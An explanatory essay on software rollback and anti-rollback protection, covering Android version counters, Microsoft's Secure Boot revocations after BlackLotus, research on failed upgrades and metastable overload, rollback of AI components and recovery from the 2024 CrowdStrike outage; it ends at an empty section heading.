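Old signed software can stay usable for more than a decade. In 2026, researchers at the security company ESET found 11 vulnerable *shims*, small programs that help Linux and other systems start on a PC, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*. Microsoft had signed them, some as long ago as 2013, and PCs still accepted them. ESET's Martin Smolár said an attacker needed only a copy of an old shim and a basic understanding of how shims work. Microsoft has since blocked all 11.

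### How a version counter works

One common defence is a counter. The device stores a number *m* where an attacker can't easily change it, and each software image (a complete copy of the system, ready to install) carries a number *n*. The maker signs *n* together with the software, so nobody else can edit it. The device starts an image only if

n ≥ m,

and after a successful start it raises *m* to *n*. The counter never goes down in normal use.

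Suppose a phone runs version 3 of its software, which has a security flaw that lets a malicious photo take over the phone. Version 4 fixes the flaw but drains the battery by lunchtime.

| Event | n | m before | Does it start? | m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone runs version 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Owner installs version 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| Owner tries to return to version 3 | 3 | 4 | No | 4 |
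| Maker reissues version 3's code as version 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes | 5 |

The phone can't distinguish an annoyed owner trying to reinstall version 3 from an attacker doing the same, so it blocks both. To bring the old code back, the maker has to rebuild it under a new version number, sign it and send it out.

Reissuing version 3's code as version 5 fixes the battery but reopens the security hole. It also raises the counter to 5, so the phone can no longer install version 4, the only version without the hole. To avoid this, the maker has to add version 4's security repair to version 3's code before reissuing it. The result is a roll-forward, and engineers have to separate the repair from the fault while customers' batteries are draining. If the repair itself drains the battery, the maker has no safe old code to reissue.

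A maker can reduce the problem by raising *n* only when a release closes a serious hole. If versions 4, 5 and 6 all have an *n* of 4, an owner can move freely between them. But in one of Android's sample configurations, *n* comes from the date of the latest security patch, so every release with newer patches blocks a return to earlier ones.

### When Android raises the counter

Google made rollback protection mandatory for phones launching with Android 9, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo's rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*.

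If a phone raised *m* before confirming that an update worked, a bad update could leave it unable to start, because the new version would crash and the counter would block the old one. Many Android phones keep the old and new systems in two separate *slots*. The documentation for Android Verified Boot, which checks the software at startup, tells makers to raise the counter only from a slot that the phone has marked as successful, and suggests doing so at the first restart after that. If version 4 crashes on startup, *m* is still 3 and the phone can go back to version 3.

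This doesn't help with the battery. Version 4 starts normally, so the phone marks it as successful, and after the next restart the owner can't go back to the old version.

The documentation describes a more lenient rule for systems that let users return to an earlier version. The device sets *m* to the highest value that still lets every working slot start. If the old slot has the value 42 and the new one has 43, *m* stays at 42. The owner can then still return to the old version, but so can an attacker. The device must also check every slot each time it starts, which can slow startup.

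Android's design does let owners return to an old version on phones that can be *unlocked*. An unlocked phone no longer has to enforce the counter. Someone must confirm the unlocking in person, typically by pressing buttons on the phone, which then erases all the user's data and resets its counters to zero. A remote attacker can't do this, and a thief who does gets a phone with no data on it. But the owner with the flat battery also loses whatever they haven't backed up, and the phone then shows a security warning every time it starts.

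### Microsoft's revocations after BlackLotus

On a PC, Secure Boot does a similar job to Android's Verified Boot. The PC's firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows, keeps a list of certificates it accepts and a list of those it forbids. Each certificate identifies a key that a company uses to sign software. To start Windows, the firmware first loads a small program called the *boot manager*.

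In 2022 Microsoft fixed Baton Drop, a hole in the Windows boot manager, but PCs still accepted the old boot managers. The BlackLotus malware exploited this by bringing back a vulnerable boot manager and using the hole to load itself before Windows and its defences. In 2023 the US National Security Agency warned administrators in its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* not to consider the threat "fully remediated" by Microsoft's patches.

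Microsoft tried to block the old boot managers in May 2023, some by version number and others one by one. It later found several ways around these blocks, writes Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*. The company then decided to revoke the 2011 certificate behind all of them. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has updated many times since, gives administrators four steps:

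1. Add Microsoft's 2023 certificate to the firmware's list of accepted certificates.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
4. Store a version number in the firmware. From then on, a boot manager with a lower number refuses to run.

If an administrator forbids the 2011 certificate on a PC that doesn't yet accept the 2023 one, the firmware won't load any Windows boot manager, and the PC won't start. Windows' own update tool prevents this mistake, but Ogbuanya warns that administrators who edit the forbidden list by hand bypass that check.

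The stored version number is a counter like Android's. If Microsoft finds a security hole in a boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate, it can raise the number to block the faulty version without revoking a certificate again.

An administrator can't undo the revocation while Secure Boot stays on. Microsoft warns that "even reformatting of the disk" won't remove it, because the PC keeps the forbidden list in its firmware. After the revocation, the PC also won't start from old recovery media, such as a USB stick made in 2022.

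Network boot makes it harder to revoke the 2011 certificate. Some companies have their PCs load the boot manager from a central server, which makes it easy to reinstall Windows on many machines. These companies first have to add the 2023 certificate to every PC that uses the server, because PCs without it won't load the new boot manager. They then have to update the server before they begin revoking the 2011 certificate, because PCs that have revoked it won't load the old boot manager.

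If a PC no longer starts, someone can open its firmware menu, turn off Secure Boot, reset the certificate lists, repair Windows and turn Secure Boot back on. But the reset can also remove the 2023 certificate, and the PC may then block its own new boot manager until someone adds the certificate again with a repair program on a USB stick.

### The lock for virtualization-based security

Microsoft (2024) describes a downgrade attack on Windows. *Virtualization-based security* keeps sensitive data, such as login credentials, in an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. An attacker with administrator rights could replace the feature's files with older, vulnerable versions and then steal the data.

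Administrators can apply a policy that blocks the vulnerable files, together with a firmware lock that ties the PC to the policy. Microsoft tells them to install the latest Windows updates first and to update their recovery media, their network boot servers and the PC's recovery environment (a small separate system for repairs) before applying the lock. If Windows is later returned to an earlier state without the policy, the PC won't start and will show no error message. It may also restart repeatedly. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock.

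By default, Microsoft turns on a milder protection that blocks the old files while Windows is running but puts no lock in the firmware, so the PC still starts if the owner uninstalls an update. Newer versions, such as Windows 11 24H2, also encrypt the protected data so that only a recent enough policy can unlock it. The owner can go back by one update and still read the data. An attacker who restores a much older policy along with the old files can start the PC but can't read the protected data.

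### Where the rollout stood in late 2026

By November 2026, more than three years after Microsoft began the boot manager revocations, it had not made them automatic or announced a date for doing so. It has promised at least six months' notice before it does. For businesses, Microsoft says it doesn't plan to apply the measures itself, so that administrators can choose the timing.

The 2023 certificate has gone out more widely. Microsoft began installing it through Windows Update on most PCs whose updates it manages, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). PCs without it still start but receive no new protection for the startup process. In September 2026, Microsoft was still adding PCs to the automatic rollout and had not published how many lacked the certificate, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už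 v říjnu 2026*.

The 2011 certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but the firmware still accepts the old boot managers unless an administrator has added the certificate to the forbidden list.

Attackers have used this gap. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes malware that resembles BlackLotus and exploits the same vulnerability. According to Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026), Kaspersky discovered the attack on diplomatic organisations in Central Asia in early 2026, and every victim had a fully updated version of Windows. None of those updates had revoked the old certificate. A Kaspersky researcher said administrators very rarely take extra steps after installing an update, and the company thinks the attackers probably counted on this.

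### How far the safeguards make up for the lost way back

Blocking old versions takes away the quickest remedy for a bad new one. The main ways engineers can reduce this drawback are to let administrators opt in gradually, delay raising the counter that blocks old versions, and test recovery media beforehand.

Microsoft has good reasons for its gradual approach. Nearly all the devices it tested accepted the changes, but VMware virtual machines (simulated computers) with Secure Boot on failed to start afterwards. Microsoft also blocked the changes on some HP and Qualcomm-based PCs because of their firmware. Even if only one PC in 10,000 failed, applying the revocation to 100 million PCs at once would leave 10,000 unable to start.

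BlackX shows the risk of waiting. The attackers already had administrator rights, so the revocation would not have kept them out of the network, but it would have closed the route they used to hide beneath Windows. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on who owns the PC. A family that nobody is likely to target can reasonably wait for Microsoft, while an embassy should probably test the revocation on one PC of each model and then apply it. The opt-in approach is weak because it relies on the embassy's administrators knowing they have a decision to make.

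Raising the counter late deals well with updates that fail to start, but it does little about faults that appear after a week unless the maker also waits a week, as Pokkunuri's teams do between the phases of a deployment. During that week an attacker can still bring back the old version, and may have learned from the update where the hole was. For most faults a short wait seems acceptable, because the phone had the same hole the day before the update.

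Recovery media help least when the new version caused the failure. For the virtualization lock, Microsoft says the recovery USB stick must carry the same Windows update as the PC. That stick can rescue a PC with a damaged disk, but if the update contains a faulty boot manager, so does the stick. The administrator then has to turn off Secure Boot, usually one PC at a time.

Microsoft's milder default avoids much of this trouble because it protects the data without stopping the PC from starting. It can't keep an old boot manager from loading malware before Windows, but it needs no action from administrators, and an owner with a bad update can still go back one version.

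## Evidence on failed returns: stored data, leftover code and overload

Pokkunuri and McKinley disagree about whether a team can know in advance that the old version will work with what the new one leaves behind. Researchers have learned much more about how upgrades fail than about how the rollbacks that follow turn out.

### Upgrade failures in eight systems

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied eight widely used programs that spread data or work over a group of machines (a *cluster*). They include the databases Cassandra and HBase, and HDFS, which stores very large files. The researchers searched the programs' public bug lists for resolved bugs that mentioned upgrades, picked reports at random and discarded any bug that would also appear in a fresh installation. This left 123 failures, two thirds of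 them from Cassandra and HDFS.

Of these failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. In 34 cases the whole cluster went down.

About two thirds of the failures happened because the two versions used different formats for some data or interpreted it differently. In 40% of these cases the data was a message between machines, so the fault should disappear once every machine runs the same version again. In the other 60% it was stored data, which remains after a rollback.

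Even then, rolling back may work. In one failure, the old version of Mesos, a program that distributes work among machines, had saved its state without an ID number. The new version needed one and crashed on every worker machine. The old version had never needed the ID, so it could presumably still have read its own files.

A fault in Cassandra also prevents rollback. Version 4.0 doesn't support one of the storage layouts that version 3.11.4 allowed, so it fails to start on a database that uses that layout. Before failing, it writes to the commit log, a file that Cassandra uses to recover recent changes after a crash. If the administrator reinstalls 3.11.4, that version crashes on log entries it doesn't recognise, so neither version will start.

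The study can't show how often rollbacks fail. Zhang and colleagues note that administrators who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it, so successful rollbacks are probably missing from the bug lists. They also warn that an upgrade can damage stored data in ways that a rollback can't easily repair. Their example is a 2014 upgrade at the file-sharing company Dropbox that caused severe data loss. The site took about two days to recover.

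### Tools that search for incompatible formats

These faults are easier to reproduce than most. All 123 failures needed at most three machines, and nearly 90% happened every time under the right conditions, regardless of timing. Yet of the 112 failures that the researchers could date, 70 were reported only after they had reached a released version.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built two tools. DUPTester simulates a three-machine cluster on one computer, upgrades it in different ways, and runs the developers' existing tests. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, 14 of which crashed the upgraded machine. In a trial on 15 known failures, it caught only 5.

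DUPChecker compares the data format definitions in two versions of a program, without running it, and reports changes that could break compatibility. It found 878 such changes in seven systems. In HBase, for example, developers had added a required field to a record, so the new version crashed on records that the old version had written without it.

*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding faults that the developers' own tests would miss. The tool uses *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and keeps the ones that produce something unusual. Fuzzing depends on speed, but upgrading a cluster can take minutes.

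UpFuzz runs each generated test on the old version first. It monitors the data that the program will save to disk, especially data whose format changes in the new version, and performs the slow upgrade only if the test produces an unusual pattern in that data.

A known Cassandra bug makes some queries return wrong results after an upgrade. A user creates a table with two rows, deletes its last column and asks for the first row. Version 2.2 returns one row. After an upgrade to 3.0, the same request returns both rows, but only if the first row ends exactly where Cassandra starts a new block of data. Few people would think to test for that. Cassandra gives no error message, so an administrator may notice the bug only after the new version has been writing data for weeks.

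UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crashed the cluster, and four lost or corrupted data. Developers have confirmed eight and fixed three.

These results support Pokkunuri's view that engineers can find many incompatibilities before a release. They also support McKinley's doubts about how many are left, because experienced developers had missed all of these in mature software. But the 20 failures, the 878 incompatibilities and the 15 bugs are all faults in upgrading. Amazon's upgrade-downgrade tests return the cluster to the old version, but none of DUPTester's scenarios do.

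### What happened when engineers rolled back

Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, come closer to measuring rollbacks themselves. They examined 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Rollback helped to end five of them, but in only one did the engineers need nothing else. That incident was a failed installation that had left a web application half installed. In the other four, the engineers also had to do further work:

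| What went wrong | What engineers did besides rolling back |
|---|---|
| An update wrote so many log entries that disks filled up | Deleted the logs |
| Someone installed year-old settings by accident | Cleared the caches |
| A database change couldn't cope with the daily peak | Added capacity |
| New settings overloaded processors worldwide | Turned features back on |

In a sixth incident, an update had put bad data in a cache. An engineer correctly suspected the update and began to roll it back, but the old version read the bad data and seemed broken too, so the engineer lost confidence and gave up. This is almost exactly McKinley's example of the letter x.

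In another case, engineers rolled back a faulty setting and, as McKinley would have predicted, ended up with a combination of settings that nobody had tested. The settings were incompatible and caused another failure.

Engineers also made the opposite mistake of keeping a harmful change. While investigating a memory leak, they noticed that the leak had started just after a change of settings, but they left the change in place because they couldn't see how it could be responsible. After hours of searching, they found that the change was the cause, and they later wished they had simply rolled it back.

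Five successes, one abandoned attempt and one new failure are too few cases to estimate a failure rate. Sillito and Kutomi also note that engineers tended to describe memorable incidents rather than routine ones. A quick, successful rollback is therefore unlikely to come up in an interview years later.

### Old versions that were missing or dangerous

*Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do about It?*, by Dumitraş and Narasimhan, describes two early cases. In 1996 the internet provider AOL rolled back an upgrade in its main data centre, but this didn't help because the upgrade had corrupted the tables that direct network traffic. The outage lasted 19 hours. In 2003 AT&T Wireless upgraded its customer management system, which depended on 15 older systems. The upgrade disrupted several key systems, and the engineers couldn't roll it back because they hadn't kept enough of the old version.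 The problems lasted three months, affected 50,000 customers a week and cost the company $100 million in revenue.

Engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital still had the old code, but returning to it made things worse, according to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight sent customers' orders to the stock market through eight servers. Its engineers installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

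On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital received orders with the flag on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without registering that the orders were already complete. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still had the flag on, so these servers started Power Peg as well. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

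The old code had been harmless the day before because nobody was setting the flag. A rollback would have been safe if the engineers had also stopped the flag from arriving. They had little time to work that out. A rehearsal on all eight servers might also have missed the problem unless the test orders had carried the flag.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A rollback can also fail when the old code and the stored data are both fine. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described what they called a *metastable failure*, in which a system stays overloaded after the cause of the overload has gone.

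Suppose a ticket website can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Its servers answer requests in the order they arrive. If a visitor's browser gets no answer within two seconds, it stops waiting and sends the request once more. An update then halves the servers' speed, and requests start to queue. Soon every visitor waits longer than two seconds, so every request arrives twice.

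| Moment | Capacity per second | New requests | Retries | Total arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Slow version running | 500 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| After the rollback | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| After engineers turn off retries | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The rollback restores the servers' full capacity of 1,000 requests a second, but 1,400 are still arriving, so the queue keeps growing. By the time the servers reach a request, the browser that sent it has given up waiting. The servers run at full capacity, but almost none of their answers reach a user, so the browsers keep retrying.

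If *L* is the number of new requests per second, *r* the number of retries for each and *C* the capacity, the overload can sustain itself when

L × (1 + r) > C.

Here 700 × 2 = 1,400, which is more than 1,000. On a quiet night with 450 requests a second, the total would be only 900, so the servers would clear the queue after the rollback and the retries would stop. Whether a rollback works can therefore depend on the traffic at the time.

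The engineers can end the overload at noon by turning off retries, turning away some visitors for a few minutes or adding servers. Once retries stop, the servers can handle 300 extra requests a second and work through the queue. Restarting the servers with an empty queue is faster, but it discards the waiting requests.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and listed 21 probable metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as faulty updates and settings. In over 55% of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover.

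In three of the 21 cases, the remedies included a rollback of settings, and in all three the engineers needed other measures too. After a faulty network change at Amazon in 2011, engineers also turned away traffic and added capacity, and the outage lasted almost 67 hours. In one incident that lasted about ten minutes, removing the trigger was enough. Huang and colleagues explain that the load on this system had been low enough for it to recover by itself, like the ticket website at night.

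Huang and colleagues also give a numerical example of how emptying a cache can overload a database. The database can handle 300 requests a second, but with a cache that answers 90% of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If someone empties the cache at that load, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Engineers can avoid this by emptying the cache a little at a time.

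Overload doesn't favor either side of the dispute, because a repaired version would face the same 1,400 requests a second as the old one. It is also uncommon. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, reports that automatic safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures, and that metastable failures are a rare exception. But Huang and colleagues traced at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade to metastable failures, so these failures matter more than their frequency suggests.

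### Rollback in systems with AI components

Many programs now contain AI models that engineers update separately from the rest of the code. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm with replaceable skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They installed new versions of the skills, then added noise to the sensors, moved the objects to unfamiliar positions, delayed the motors, or did all three at once. When a skill began to perform badly, the system tried to restore its previous version.

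The researchers ran the experiment five times with 48 rollbacks each. Of the 240 rollbacks, 191 (79.6%) returned the robot to a safe, working condition. The rate was between 78% and 82% for each of the four kinds of disturbance. Even after a rollback, the robot's success at its tasks recovered only partly, as one would expect, since the old skill still had to work with the noisy sensors and slow motors.

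Qin and colleagues also describe how an upgrade can disable its own rollback. A new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips the step that checks whether the hand is aligned with the object. Each movement stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relies on the alignment check. They estimated that if they stopped checking new skills for this sort of problem before installing them, the success rate of rollbacks would fall from 79.6% to 58.3%. They based this estimate mostly on recorded data instead of rerunning the whole experiment.

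The 79.6% applies to one simulated robot and disturbances the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often rollbacks fail elsewhere. It does show the difference between restoring a version and restoring a working system. In the same group's deployment experiment, Qin and colleagues checked only that the right version was running.

AI search systems have a problem with stored data that ordinary databases don't. An *embedding model* turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A company that wants to search its documents by meaning runs them all through the model and stores the lists in an *index*. The model converts each question the same way, and the system returns the documents whose lists are closest.

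Each model works out its own numbering during training, so the lists from two models aren't comparable. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a shop has one document about refunds and one about opening hours:

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund document | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Opening hours document | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
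| "How do I get my money back?" | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |

A common way to measure closeness is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. When the old model encodes both the question and the documents, the question scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 against the refund document and 0.1 against the opening hours. The new model gives the same scores when it encodes both, so each model works well with its own index.

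Now the shop upgrades to the new model, rebuilds the index and then rolls back only the model. The old model turns the question into (0.9, 0.1), but the rebuilt index stores the refund document as (0, 1). The refund document scores 0.1 and the opening hours score 0.9, so customers asking about refunds get the opening hours. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search usually stops with an error, which is easier to notice.

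The shop therefore has to restore the old index along with the old model. If it has deleted the old index, it must run every document through the old model again. At 1,000 documents a second, 10 million documents would take almost three hours. A safer method, similar to expand-and-contract, is to keep both indexes for a while and add each new document to both. This works only while the old model is available, because the shop needs it to process new questions as well as documents.

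*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback of an AI agent as a tested procedure, not as an instruction to restore an earlier prompt. It lists the agent's memory format and tool versions among the things engineers may have to restore.

### What data would settle the dispute

Companies often track how long they take to recover from a bad release, but this figure combines rollbacks and roll-forwards, according to *Change Failure Detection*, a guide from Datadog, which sells monitoring tools. The Teams study that Satarin summarised separates the two, but it counts only the rollbacks that ended an incident. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of rollbacks that engineers tried without success.

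A useful record would cover every attempted rollback, including routine ones. It would note how long the new version had run, how many changes the release contained, whether the team had tested the rollback beforehand, whether the service recovered, and what else the engineers had to repair. Recording the same details for forward repairs would allow the two methods to be compared. To keep either method from getting the easier cases, a company could choose between them at random whenever the engineers considered both safe.

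Evaluating Pokkunuri's preparations is simpler. Suppose 5% of untested rollbacks fail and testing halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 900 tested and 900 untested rollbacks to detect the difference reliably. If one release in fifty is rolled back, that would take about 90,000 releases. Zhang and colleagues cite a large internet company that makes thousands of deployments a day, and at 3,000 a day it would have enough data in a month. If tested rollbacks failed about as often as untested ones, McKinley would be right that teams can't know beforehand whether the old version will work. If tested rollbacks almost never failed, the extra work Pokkunuri's teams do before each release would be easier to justify.

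## Whether a fix can reach a device that no longer starts

Knight Capital's engineers went back to the wrong code, but they could reach all eight servers. Some updates prevent rollback by stopping the device from running. To replace its software over the internet, a device has to start, connect to a network, download the files and install them. If an update makes it crash before it can finish these steps, the maker can put the old version back on the download server within minutes, but the device will never install it.

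A device that crashes each time it starts is in a *boot loop*. Most computers restart by themselves after a crash, which usually helps, but in a boot loop each restart loads the same faulty software.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product for companies. Its *sensor*, a program that runs on each PC, watches for signs of an attack. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends the sensors small files of rules describing newly discovered attack techniques. The files contain only data, so the company can release them without changing the program.

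The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike updated the sensor to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange messages. The definition of the new kind of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). For months this had no effect because every rule, including those in CrowdStrike's tests, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never needed to read the missing one.

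On 19 July 2024 the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release approved them because it was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' PCs, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, got an invalid memory address and crashed. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole PC.

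CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, and reverted them at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). Only PCs that were online during those 78 minutes were at risk. An office laptop that was off overnight downloaded the good file in the morning and had no trouble. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

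This rollback was quick and clean. The old rules worked, and PCs that were still running needed no repair. But it did not help PCs that crashed before they could download the old rules.

A staged rollout would have limited the damage, because a crash like this shows up within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the sensors first and stopped there, about 85,000 PCs would have crashed. The company concluded it should release every new rule in stages. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and gave customers more control over when they receive rules.

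### Why restarting saved some PCs

CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) told customers to restart a crashed PC first, to give it a chance to download the good file. It strongly recommended a network cable, because a PC connects considerably faster by cable than over Wi-Fi. Microsoft's support article *KB5042421* reported that some customers got their PCs working again after several restarts.

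These PCs had won a race. The sensor's driver loads early in the startup, so that it can catch malware that starts early too. It crashed when Windows next notified it of activity that the new rules covered. If *n* is the time the PC takes to connect to the network, *d* the time it takes to download the file and *c* the time until the crash, the PC recovers when

n + d < c.

Suppose a PC crashes 30 seconds after it starts and needs 2 seconds to download the corrected file. It gets the file in time if it connects by cable in 20 seconds, but not if it takes 40 seconds to join the Wi-Fi. Once the corrected file is on the disk, the sensor uses it even if the bad one is still there, because the newer file takes precedence.

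Startup timing varies a little from one start to the next, so repeated attempts can help. If each restart has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of fifteen restarts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. But restarting won't help a PC that always connects too late, and its owner can't easily tell which kind of PC it is.

### Repairing PCs by hand

When restarting failed, somebody had to remove the bad file from the PC in three stages:

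1. Start the PC in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, or in its recovery environment.
2. Find the folder where CrowdStrike keeps its files and delete the faulty one.
3. Restart the PC normally.

Microsoft's instructions for safe mode have twelve steps, including typed commands. If a technician needs 15 minutes for each PC, they can fix 32 in an eight-hour day, so a company with 3,000 crashed PCs needs about 94 days of technician work.

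Disk encryption made the job harder. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that keeps a thief from reading the disk of a stolen laptop. A security chip normally unlocks the disk when Windows starts in the usual way. If the PC starts from something else, such as a USB stick, BitLocker may ask for a 48-digit recovery key. Companies usually store these keys centrally, and if the server that holds them has also crashed, technicians have to repair it first.

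Microsoft (2024) released a repair tool that runs from a USB stick and has two options. The recommended option starts a small separate system and deletes the faulty file, but may need the PC's recovery key. The other starts the PC's own Windows in safe mode, which often avoids the need for the key, but somebody has to sign in with an administrator account. Technicians could also start PCs over the office network if the PCs were on the same part of it as the repair server. If neither the USB stick nor the network worked, Microsoft suggested that reinstalling the PC's software might.

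Owners of cloud virtual machines had an easier way. They could detach a crashed machine's disk, connect it to a healthy machine, delete the file there and put the disk back. They could also return the machine to a snapshot from before 04:09, though this lost any data saved since then. Both methods worked because the cloud provider's systems, which manage the disks, kept running while Windows didn't. For office PCs, Microsoft's support article also suggested System Restore, a more limited option that can return Windows to an earlier state saved on the PC's own disk and takes up to 15 minutes.

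By 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike. That figure includes PCs that never crashed, so it isn't the share of crashed PCs that customers had repaired. If 25 million PCs ran the sensor, for example, the missing 1% would be 250,000 PCs, or about 3% of those that crashed. The number online varies by about 1% from week to week, so the missing 1% might have been normal variation.

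### Keeping the old version on the device

Devices that use two-slot (A/B) updates, including many Android phones, don't need to download the old version to return to it. They run from one slot while installing the update in the other. The *bootloader*, a small program that runs before the main system, chooses which slot to start.

Suppose a phone runs version 1 from slot A and downloads version 2 into slot B while its owner is using it. The phone marks slot B as being on trial, with three tries. In this example version 2 crashes on every start:

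| Event | Slot started | Tries left for version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone installs version 2 in the background | A | 3 | Version 1 keeps running |
| First restart | B | 2 | Crash |
| Second restart | B | 1 | Crash |
| Third restart | B | 0 | Crash |
| Fourth restart | A | 0 | Version 1 runs again |

The bootloader subtracts a try before it starts version 2, because a version that crashes may be unable to record its own failure. If version 2 freezes instead of crashing, a hardware timer can force a restart. If version 2 starts properly, the phone marks slot B as successful and stops counting tries.

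The whole sequence takes a few minutes and needs neither a network nor a technician. The maker doesn't have to know about the fault. The drawback is that a system that takes up 4 gigabytes needs 8 gigabytes of storage, which matters more in a cheap doorbell than in a phone.

A two-slot device can still get stuck if its trial of a new version misses a fault. If version 2 reaches the home screen but can't connect to Wi-Fi, a phone that checks only for the home screen will keep it, and then can't download the repair. A sensible trial therefore includes contacting the update server. Faults that take a week to appear also pass the trial, and by the time they do appear, the phone may have raised its anti-rollback counter, so the old slot no longer starts.

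The two slots usually share the owner's data, so after a rollback version 1 may have to use files that version 2 has already converted. CrowdStrike's faulty rules file would have caused a similar problem. CrowdStrike sends out rules several times a day, separately from updates to Windows or the sensor. If a device kept these files in the shared storage, both slots would load the bad file and crash. The device would also need a fallback for the rules, such as returning to the previous file after two crashes in a row.

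The bootloader itself is another weak point, because it has to work before the device can choose a slot.

### Fetching a repair through the recovery environment

An ordinary Windows PC has one full copy of Windows and a small recovery environment. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft built a feature that lets the recovery environment go online and look for a repair. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes how it works on recent versions of Windows 11:

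1. Windows fails to start several times in a row, and the PC switches to the recovery environment.
2. The recovery environment connects to the network.
3. It searches Windows Update for a repair.
4. If there is one, the PC downloads it, applies it and restarts.
5. If Windows still doesn't start, the PC goes back to the recovery environment and the process repeats.

With Quick Machine Recovery, the PC doesn't have to download the repair before Windows crashes, because the recovery environment downloads it while the faulty copy of Windows isn't running. The feature applies whatever repair Microsoft has published, which for a fault like CrowdStrike's could be a short program that deletes one file. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, emphasises that the feature "does not 'roll back' PCs" and depends entirely on Microsoft having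 a fix to offer.

Microsoft therefore has to know about the fault. According to its announcement of the feature, it analyses crash data from the affected PCs to find what they have in common. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* says the feature is for a "known, widespread issue". If a single PC won't start because its disk is failing, the search finds nothing and the owner has to use the older recovery tools. When the fault is in another company's software, that company may also have to help, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

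A repair also has to exist when the PC searches for it. By default, a Windows 11 PC searches once and, if it finds nothing, guides the user to other options. A PC that crashed at 04:15 on the day of the outage and searched five minutes later would probably have searched too early, because CrowdStrike didn't withdraw its rules for another hour. Administrators can set PCs to keep searching at intervals, which seems better for an office full of unattended PCs.

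The network is another obstacle. The recovery environment can connect only by cable or by Wi-Fi with a shared password. In an office where employees sign in to the Wi-Fi with their own accounts, somebody may have to plug in cables.

Quick machine recovery is on by default for home users and off by default on PCs that a company manages, so that organisations can choose their own settings. The CrowdStrike outage mostly hit company-managed PCs. In October 2026 Microsoft extended the feature to Windows Server 2025, where it is also off by default, according to its *Configure quick machine recovery by using Group Policy* (2026). A server that an administrator has never configured will therefore stay down in the next such outage, even if Microsoft publishes a repair within an hour.

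Miller also expects that BitLocker will interfere, so technicians will probably still have to work on individual PCs. Microsoft says the feature can recover a device without manual intervention, but calls it "best-effort" and admits that it won't find a solution for every fault. Both may be right, depending on whether a particular repair needs access to the encrypted part of the disk.

### Updates that broke the recovery environment

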